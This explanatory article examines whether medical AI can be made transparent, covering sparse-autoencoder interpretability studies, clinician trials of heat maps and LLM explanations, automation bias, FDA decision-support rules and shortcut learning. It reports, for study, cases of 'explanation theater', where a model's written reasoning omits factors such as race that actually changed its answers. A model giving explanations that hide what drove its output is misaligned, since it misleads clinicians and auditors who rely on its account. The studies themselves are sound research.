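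Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of written reasoning. On a hard case, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down intermediate steps, much as most people need paper for long division. The hospital calls this "necessity-based transparency". On an easy case, the model may write an explanation only because it was trained to, and could have given the same answer without one. The second kind is less dependable, and developers might lose it by making a model faster. The hospital also warns of "explanation theater", in which a model learns to write reasoning that sounds logical but does not reflect how it reached the answer.

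If this is right, written reasoning is most likely to be faithful when the problem is hard. That would suit doctors, who need the most help with hard cases. But even when the written steps are necessary, they may be incomplete. The page gives an argument but no measurements, so we can't tell from it how often any of this happens in a particular model.

Researchers can adapt the methods used on images to measure how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. One approach is to add something to the question that should not decide the answer, such as a note that a senior colleague suspects a blood clot in the lung. Suppose adding this note to 100 cases changes the model's diagnosis in 40 of them, and the written reasoning mentions the colleague's opinion in only ten of those. In the other 30, the reasoning left out the note's influence. A hospital could run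 this test on its own cases. If the model's answers vary randomly, the hospital would have to run each version of a case several times, because some diagnoses would change even without the note.

A researcher can also interfere with the reasoning, by cutting it off halfway or changing "the scan shows no clot" to "the scan shows a clot", and then ask the model for its final answer. If the answer almost never changes, the model probably did not depend on those sentences. However, a good model may correct the false statement, which would also leave the answer unchanged. If the answer does change, the sentences had an effect, but they may have left out other things that mattered.

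Written reasoning is harder to check than a LIME formula, which produces a number that someone can compare with the model's output. A paragraph about chest pain comes with no estimate of its own error. It is also more persuasive, because it uses the same medical terms and order of argument as a colleague's note. A doctor can catch false statements by checking them against the patient's records, but this will not reveal a factor that the model left out of its explanation.

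Some omissions in a model's explanations are visible only across many patients. Massachusetts General Hospital gives the example of a model whose explanations make clinical sense in every case, but whose recommendations vary with patients' insurance or postcode. A doctor reading one explanation at a time would not see the pattern. A hospital could look for it by comparing recommendations for similar patients, or by changing only the insurance details in a few hundred records and rerunning the model.

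## Can a neural network's internal workings be read directly?

Rerunning a model with altered insurance details can show that insurance affects its recommendations, but not how the network produces the effect. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how by recording the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes a scan or a sentence, and looking for patterns that a person would recognise. They then change those patterns while the network is running and see what happens to the output. LIME and SHAP only describe how outputs depend on inputs.

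*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of reading a neural network's internal workings to the 1980s. It reports that by mid-2024 researchers could apply the field's main tool to models with billions of weights. Others have since tried the tool on medical models.

### Why one unit rarely stands for one concept

The obvious way to read a network is to see what activates each of its units. Early researchers found some units that tracked a single thing, such as brackets in a text, but a unit may also respond to several unrelated things. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network can hold more concepts than it has units if each concept is a pattern across several units.

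An invented example fits three X-ray findings into two units, whose activations can be negative:

| Finding | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 1 | 0 |
| Fluid around the lung | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rib fracture | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a finding, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that finding's row, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. An X-ray that shows only a pacemaker scores 1 for pacemaker and 0 for the others. If it shows a pacemaker and fluid, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each of those two findings scores only 0.5. If all three findings are present, the activations cancel out and the network detects nothing. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. Anyone who studied unit 1 alone would see it rise for pacemakers and fall for fluid and fractures, and could not give it a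 sensible name.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the patterns

In a real network nobody has the table, so researchers try to recover it. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns the activations into a longer list of numbers called features, most of which should be zero at any one time. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use a standard version on a model for prostate tissue:

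h = max(0, W<sub>e</sub>(z − b<sub>d</sub>) + b<sub>e</sub>)

ẑ = W<sub>d</sub>h + b<sub>d</sub>

Here z is the list of activations and h is the list of features. W<sub>e</sub> and W<sub>d</sub> are grids of weights, and b<sub>e</sub> and b<sub>d</sub> are fixed offsets. The second line rebuilds the activations from the features, each of which adds its own pattern, like a row in the table above, in proportion to its strength. Witte and colleagues turn 768 activations into 3,840 features. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

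L = ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖h‖<sub>1</sub>

The first term adds up the squared differences between the rebuilt activations and the originals, so the features have to preserve the information. The second adds up the strengths of all the features and multiplies the total by λ, a number the researchers choose. This penalises every active feature and so favours descriptions that use only a few. Without the second term, the features could rebuild the activations perfectly and still be as tangled as the original units.

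The penalty can also distort the result. Suppose λ is 0.1 and every feature's pattern has a length of 1, as the rows above do. Describing a pacemaker and fluid with two separate features at full strength adds a penalty of 0.2. A single feature for "pacemaker with fluid" would rebuild the same activations with a penalty of 0.1. If the two findings often occur together, training may produce the combined feature, because shorter descriptions lower the loss whether or not they make medical sense.

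Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Either way, someone has to work out what each feature represents, usually by looking at the images or sentences that activate it most.

### Switching features off and on

Researchers can name a feature for what it seems to represent, but the network may not use that feature to make its predictions. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers may be able to tell from a model's activations which scanner took an image, even if the model's predictions do not depend on the scanner.

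To test whether a feature matters, researchers set it to zero (ablation) or increase it (steering), let the rest of the calculation continue, and check whether the output changes. Almost any disturbance can change the output, so a good experiment also removes randomly chosen features for comparison.

*Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) links features inside a neural network to named gland arrangements in prostate cancer. Pathologists grade the disease by how the glands are arranged, using patterns 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the most abnormal. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the activations of a large pathology model, then adjusted it to match outlines that panels of three pathologists had drawn on 812 tissue samples. This tied 69 of the features to six named arrangements, such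 as well-formed glands. Another network graded the tissue from all 2,048 features.

On 100 slides, the team removed the named features for each pattern and counted how many areas the network still assigned to it. They compared this with removing 20 random sets of unnamed features that were equally numerous and about as active:

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas assigned to the pattern | Range for the random sets |
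|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The grades depended on the named features. Removing the features for well-formed glands, which mark pattern 3, increased the areas graded as pattern 4 by 52%, so the network seems to treat tissue without this evidence as more abnormal. But nearly half of the pattern 4 areas kept their grade, which means part of the evidence for pattern 4 is among the 1,979 unnamed features.

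This is unusually strong evidence that named features affect a medical output. However, Zafeiriou and colleagues designed the system to be readable, using the pathologists' labels to shape the features and training the grading network on those features from the start. Their network scored 0.728 for overlap with the reference grading, and a similar network that used the original activations scored 0.742, so such a system can work with little loss of accuracy. The experiment does not show that an investigator could read a network that a manufacturer had already trained in the ordinary way.

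### Tissue slides

Pathology has produced some of the most encouraging results, partly because experts can look at the tissue that activates a feature. In a blinded study for *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting features, two pathologists judged that 82% of the sets of images showed a single concept. These included the sets for 32 of the 38 features that the software had labelled as mixtures, mostly because one kind of tissue structure can occur in several diagnoses. The pathologists did not assess whether any diagnosis depended on the features.

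Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues worked on a larger scale in *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models*, using 120 million image patches from 32 types of cancer. They obtained about 10,000 features, and 30 at a time accounted for over 80% of the variation in the model's activations. They also built an image generator that shows how tissue would look if one feature became stronger. Strengthening a "lymphocyte" feature, for example, made more of these immune cells appear, which tests the feature's label better than looking at a few typical images. Some features represented folds in the tissue, and switching them off made models rely less on such preparation artifacts.

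Witte and colleagues looked for shortcuts in a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return within five years of surgery. They had images of the same 8,141 tissue samples from two scanners, so they could find the features that best distinguished the scanners and remove them. Removing 256 features raised the average AUC on images from these scanners from 0.693 to 0.696. On four sets of images that differed in preparation or scanning, the AUC was 0.614 with the original activations and 0.622 after the team removed 3,500 of the 3,840 features. Removing features linked to the scanner therefore helped only slightly, and on one of the four sets it made the model do worse however many features they removed.

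### Chest X-rays

Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts chest X-ray reports. They extracted 16,384 features and asked another AI model, GPT-4o, to describe each one from 50 examples. They tested how well each description predicted when its feature would be active in up to 200 new examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Only 288 descriptions, or 1.8%, scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5.

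These figures do not measure how many features a radiologist could name. The team gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted that it could interpret X-rays, so it may have missed anything visible only in the images. In the *Histoscope* study, the pathologists saw the images themselves, which may help explain why their figure was so much higher.

Steering MAIRA-2 caused more unintended changes than intended ones. Researchers raised selected features while the model wrote reports on 7,906 X-ray studies, and an AI judge compared the new reports with the originals. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed solely in the intended way. In one case, raising a feature described as "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" added two unrelated findings to the report, a collapsed lung and fluid on the left side. A description that predicts when a feature is active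 can therefore reveal little about how the feature affects the output.

*Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) avoids the naming problem by choosing features according to how removing them changes particular kinds of report error. This could help a developer reduce errors, but a doctor would not learn from it what the features mean.

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched for a known shortcut, the text that hospitals print in the corner of an X-ray. They examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each patch of an image receives. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, one head concentrated on the top left corner in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over that corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by about half in those images and hardly changed in the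 rest.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then removed the same head from a network trained to diagnose chest X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had concentrated on the corner and in 5.2% of the others. When they removed three suspect heads, it changed in 9.8% and 11.7% respectively. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, and that auditing a network's internals can find things that testing its outputs cannot.

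The results are equally consistent with a diagnosis that did not depend on the text. The painting experiment measured where the head's attention went, not what the classifier diagnosed. Comparing the diagnoses before and after painting over the text would be a more direct test, and it would not require looking inside the network.

### Heart tracings and patient records

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and doctors take standard measurements from it, such as the heart rate. In *ECG-InterpBench*, Duan and Qiu (2026) used 450 sparse autoencoders with different settings to check whether individual features in six ECG models followed 49 of these measurements. Depending on the model, between 66% and 81% of the measurements had a feature with a correlation of at least 0.2 on new patients. That is a low bar, because a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the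 variation in a measurement. The autoencoders rebuilt one model's activations more accurately than the others', but its individual features were among the worst matches for the measurements. Duan and Qiu did not test whether removing features changed predictions, and they do not claim that the results are useful in the clinic.

Researchers have weaker evidence for models that process patient records. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, altered features in a model that processes sequences of clinical events. In three of four conditions, the effects were larger than those of random changes, but the differences were not statistically significant.

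### A racial association in language models

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used this method on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 language model to look for features that predicted whether a hospital discharge summary was about a Black or a white patient. The most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American", as expected, but also, troublingly, to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

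Ahsan and Wallace then raised this feature while the models read 500 patient summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a similar feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race as a factor, so a doctor who read it would not have learned that race had influenced the answers.

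These increases do not measure how much race affects the models in ordinary use. The researchers chose the steering strength partly because it produced many "yes" answers. Removing race-related features in more realistic tasks, such as deciding whether a patient needed pain relief, changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. Telling the models not to make assumptions about race reduced the racial difference in four of the five tests but made them overcorrect in another.

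Ahsan and Wallace also found racial differences in all five tests by changing the patient's stated race and comparing the answers, which was enough to detect the bias without looking at internal features. Those features added a clue about what the model associated with race, which could suggest further tests.

### What remains unread

The features an autoencoder finds depend on its settings and on the random numbers that training starts from. Sainsbury and colleagues found that only 21% of their features reappeared when they retrained from a different random start, and they advise treating individual features as illustrations. *CADENCE* (2026) extracts 8,192 features from an ECG model, using settings chosen partly for how many interpretable features they produced. This is sensible for finding interpretable features, but it makes the number found a poor measure of how interpretable the model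 is.

Groups of features can be more stable than single ones. When Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated their training, five of their six maps of gland arrangements kept almost the same accuracy. The AUC of the sixth, for dead tissue inside a tumour, varied from 0.719 to 0.860.

Much of the computation also stays unexplained. In the prostate study, the features typically failed to reproduce 16% to 27% of the activations, depending on the source of the images. More hopefully, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports that just ten features could recover up to 87.8% of a medical image model's performance on later tasks. But a rare failure could easily depend on what the features leave out. Features from one layer also show only what information is present there, not how the earlier layers calculated it from the pixels.

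The names given to features can also be badly wrong. A public database described one of the Gemma features as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. Another, supposedly about building highways, responded to the word "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace corrected these descriptions using examples from clinical text. An auditor who relied on the original names could have dismissed both features as irrelevant to medicine.

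For these reasons, a search that finds no harmful feature is weak evidence that none exists. In MAIRA-2, a shortcut could be among the 7,500 features whose descriptions did no better than chance. Automated searches can also depend on a description of the shortcut, and in practice an auditor often doesn't know which shortcut to describe. For an audit in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent pictures of what activates each feature in a model for collapsed lungs. The agent scored every feature from 0, for real evidence of the disease, to 10, for a misleading cue. The researchers had told it that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data also had a chest drain, and that the model might be detecting the drain.

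### How this compares with opening a device

An engineer who examines a broken valve or a faulty program can say which part failed and what it was supposed to do. Researchers can now sometimes identify which features of a neural network are responsible for an output, by showing that the output disappears when they remove those features. But they can only guess from examples what a feature is for, because nobody designed the feature for a purpose. A doctor can still say whether a diagnosis should depend on it. If a feature for chest drains drives the diagnosis of a collapsed lung, that is a fault even though no specification forbids it.

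Repairs to a neural network are less dependable than repairs to the Therac-25, where setting one counter to a fixed value removed the error. Switching off a feature may leave the same information elsewhere in the network or change something unrelated, as happened with the telephone feature. Neural networks also have no real equivalent of the engineer's list of parts and their possible failures, since a second autoencoder may produce a different list of features for the same network.

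Supporters think these methods will improve enough to help with safety decisions. *The Geometry of Concepts* argues that studying a model's internals has already shown promise in audits for goals that its developers did not intend. Kim and colleagues see their method as a way to check that a pathology model relies on disease rather than slide preparation. Bouzid and colleagues are more cautious but hope that readable features will help developers build safer models.

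Barez and colleagues doubt that current methods can deal with the most serious failures, and warn that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence. Ahsan and Wallace argue that if a model's representation of race is mixed up with its representation of illness, a feature with a harmless medical name may also carry racial information. An auditor would then have to check what else every such feature contained.

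The evidence so far supports using these methods to decide what to test, but not to certify that a model is safe. If a feature responds to chest drains, a hospital has good reason to compare the model's results on patients with and without a drain. If the model misses collapsed lungs in patients without one, the hospital has found a dangerous fault, even if the feature's label was not exactly right.

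## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong output?

Tools for reading a network's internals are mainly for developers and auditors. A doctor sees an output, sometimes with a heat map or a paragraph of reasoning, and has to decide whether to accept it. An explanation protects the patient only if it leads doctors to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Researchers have to test clinicians to find out whether it does. Checking that the explanation matches what the network computed is not enough, because a doctor may misread an accurate heat map or learn something useful from a rough one.

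### Deliberately biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known test in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that everyone saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to get a heat map with each prediction and 231 to get the prediction alone.

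Some predictions came from models that the team had biased on purpose. One example, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, and not the lungs. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The models changed that figure by these amounts, in percentage points:

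| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians who saw heat maps that should have exposed the models' bias still did about nine points worse than with no AI. Most of the decline came from diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have. Jabbour's team had made the errors obvious because they expected people to notice them, so a subtler fault would probably be even harder to catch. However, the study was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average. Clinicians on a ward might check more carefully, or they might be too busy to check.

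### Heat maps that raised accuracy

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, got a more encouraging result. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. Everyone saw the same score from a model, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the map. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms.

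Senoner and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists agreed with the model when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. From the model's own accuracy, we can work out that it was right on 45 images and wrong on five. This gives the following averages for each radiologist, rounded separately:

| | Score alone | Score with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (45 images): radiologist agreed | 32.6 (72.4%) | 36.9 (82.1%) |
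| Model wrong (5 images): radiologist overruled it | 2.9 (57.7%) | 2.5 (50.8%) |
| Correct answers out of 50 | 35.5 | 39.5 |

With the maps, radiologists accepted more of the right outputs, but also slightly more of the wrong ones. There were only five wrong outputs, so the increase in wrong ones accepted could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the maps helped anyone catch an error. If radiologists accepted right and wrong outputs at the same rates with a worse model, the maps would still increase the number of correct answers until the model was wrong on about 58% of images. A hospital's accuracy could therefore improve while its radiologists became worse at catching the model's mistakes.

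Hatherley and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that heat maps help experts overrule wrong predictions. Heat maps had that effect only in the other half of the trial, in which 48 Siemens factory workers inspected pictures of circuit boards for defects. The workers overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions with heat maps and 86.4% without them. Their balanced accuracy was also higher with heat maps, at 96.3% compared with 88.6%.

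### Later trials

Other comparisons have found small gains or none. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a mean balanced accuracy of 79.9% with a model's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised it to 88.5%, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, including this one, as having a low risk of bias.

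Some positive results depend on what researchers compare the explanations with. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested 121 people. They detected 10% of infections using a standard clinical rule and about 60% with a model's advice. But the figure was almost the same (60% to 62%) whether they saw explanations or only information about the model's performance, so the trial is good evidence that the model helps but weak evidence that explanations do.

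*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is a review of 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. These counts give small studies the same weight as large ones, and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

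### Explanations written by a language model

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether the form of an explanation matters. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others got advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

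| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the model. This was true compared with the ranked list, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. They did better partly because they accepted more right answers, and partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the team looked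 only at cases where all three forms were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

The ranked list did worst even though doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so people stop considering others. They also report that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so radiologists who overruled it often replaced a right answer with a wrong one. As a model improves, explanations that persuade doctors to agree with it increase accuracy more, but doctors also get less practice at spotting errors.

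### Why the results differ

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

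| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Jackson and colleagues found two other studies in which experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. In another study, experts benefited from explanations when the model was unsure, but less experienced clinicians did not. However, one study found that experts who considered explanations useful performed worse.

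Explanations also help more when the reader can see the error in them. Factory workers in Senoner's study had a picture of a faultless circuit board beside the one they were inspecting. If the heat map highlighted a component that looked the same in both pictures, the alarm was probably false. Radiologists have no such reference for a patient's lungs, so one who sees a highlighted patch of normal tissue may wonder whether it hides a faint tumour. Clinicians in Jabbour's study had an even harder task, because they had to realise that highlighted bones meant the model was responding to age. Jabbour says that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

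Time pressure is a plausible cause too, but these trials do not isolate it. Senoner's radiologists took about ten seconds per image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six written cases, more than 12 minutes per case. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Even with that much time, this group scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the average loss there was about 28 points.

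### Ways to reduce automation bias

Training alone does not seem to be enough. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Hatherley and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting quick judgments so that people have to think. For example, software could make doctors wait 30 seconds for the output or record their own diagnosis first. Recording a diagnosis first is appealing because it gives doctors something to compare the output with. The neurosurgeons judged every scan alone before they saw the model's prediction, and the prediction still improved their accuracy. But no group saw the prediction first, so the trial cannot show whether judging alone helped them catch errors.

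Asking doctors for their judgment first could also make them too reluctant to change their minds. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. Jackson and colleagues report that in real hospitals, clinicians have rejected advice that conflicted with their first impression, and patients' outcomes did not change. Asking first may prevent some harm from wrong outputs but lose some of the benefit of right ones. Hatherley and colleagues also suggest showing several recommendations instead of one, but the ranked list in Spitzer's trial made radiologists more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis.

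A trial of a different remedy had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors with AI training reviewed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and each recommendation came with a coloured traffic light and an average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these additions (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

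The traffic light gives the doctor a second opinion on whether ChatGPT's answer is right. This may be more useful at the bedside than an explanation of how ChatGPT reached the answer, which the light does not provide. The trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. The method would also fail if all the models made the same mistake, and a light that wrongly showed green might make doctors less careful. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, showing a model's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the model appeared highly certain.

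### The FDA's independent-review test

American law assumes that doctors can often check a recommendation for themselves. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, and so avoids the FDA's device rules, if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
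3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently and not rely primarily on it.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It revised this guidance on January 6, 2026, for the first time since 2022, and replaced that version on January 29 with the current one, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribes in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley calls the changes from the 2022 version incremental.

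The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how it was built and tested, and how well it performed. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. According to the guidance, doctors will find a recommendation easier to understand if they can see how the logic applied to that patient. But the guidance lists machine learning among the methods a maker might describe, and it does not explicitly require a model whose calculations a doctor can follow. A black box could therefore meet the condition if the maker described it well enough.

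Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA says automation bias increases when people must act quickly. For example, the agency would not enforce device rules against a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts. The agency would regulate the same tool as a device if the tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could describe much of health care.

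The trials give this test only partial support. Jabbour's and Senoner's studies do not bear on it directly, because software that analyses X-rays counts as a device however well its output is explained. The trials with written cases are more relevant. The Pakistani doctors had the time and resources to check ChatGPT's recommendations, but the errors still lowered their scores, so being able to review a recommendation did not ensure that they caught its mistakes.

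But those doctors did not have all the information that the guidance recommends. The traffic-light trial came closer by giving doctors a figure for past performance and a warning about the individual case, and they did better. This suggests that the FDA is right to ask for both. The agency also counts a ranked list of options as support for a doctor's judgment. Spitzer's results make that look less safe, although they come from one trial with an old model.

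The fourth condition is also weak because it depends on what the maker intends the software to do. The guidance says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation in practice. A stronger test would put deliberate errors into the recommendations and measure how many doctors rejected them, as several of these trials did.

### Who should answer for a wrong output

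The same doubts about doctors' ability to catch errors have come up in the debate over generative AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. These groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules.

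The evidence supports much of the provider groups' argument, though they have an interest in limiting their liability. A maker can look for patterns in a model's errors that a doctor, who sees one output at a time, would miss. If clinicians miss a fault as plain as the one in Jabbour's biased models, a rule that relies on them to catch such faults will not protect patients well.

However, doctors do catch some errors. Senoner's model found only 71.4% of the lung lesions, while the radiologists who used it found 90.4%. Makers also have little control over whether a hospital uses a tool on the right patients or gives staff enough time to check its output. The American Medical Association (AMA) takes account of this in a recent brief that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for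 clinical AI*). Under such a division, a developer could be held responsible for a model that misses tumours in the patients it was designed for, and a hospital for using the model on other patients.

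## Can testing find hidden faults without opening the model?

If doctors often miss a model's mistakes, developers and hospitals need to find its faults before it reaches patients. They usually test the model on patients whose diagnoses they already know. This can fail when the model has learned a shortcut, because the test patients often come from the same hospitals as the training patients. The shortcut then works for the test patients too, and the model gets a high score by using it.

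### A pneumonia network that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed signs of pneumonia, and from the NIH, where only 1.2% did. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from these two sources but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

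A program given only the source of each X-ray would also have scored well. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pick one of each at random, there is a 73% chance (0.91 × 0.80) that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so the program correctly ranks the pneumonia X-ray higher. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same place, and guessing gets half of them right. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

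A second network, trained to identify which hospital each X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but the network could also identify the hospital from most regions of the image alone.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the team drew 10,000 patients from each place and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them:

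| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two places | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to pneumonia, the network's score rose on familiar hospitals but not in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the last column is imprecise, but the gaps in the lower two rows are too large to be due to chance.

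The team could have spotted the problem without the Indiana data. The original network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. Both are far below 0.931, because knowing the hospital doesn't help when every patient comes from the same one.

### Matched patients and marked skin

Shortcuts can also come from the way a hospital handles its patients. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. Similar networks identified the scanner model from the image almost without error, and often detected whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. Such facts help predict fractures because doctors treat patients differently when they suspect one. Without any image, these facts predicted fractures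 with an AUC of 0.89.

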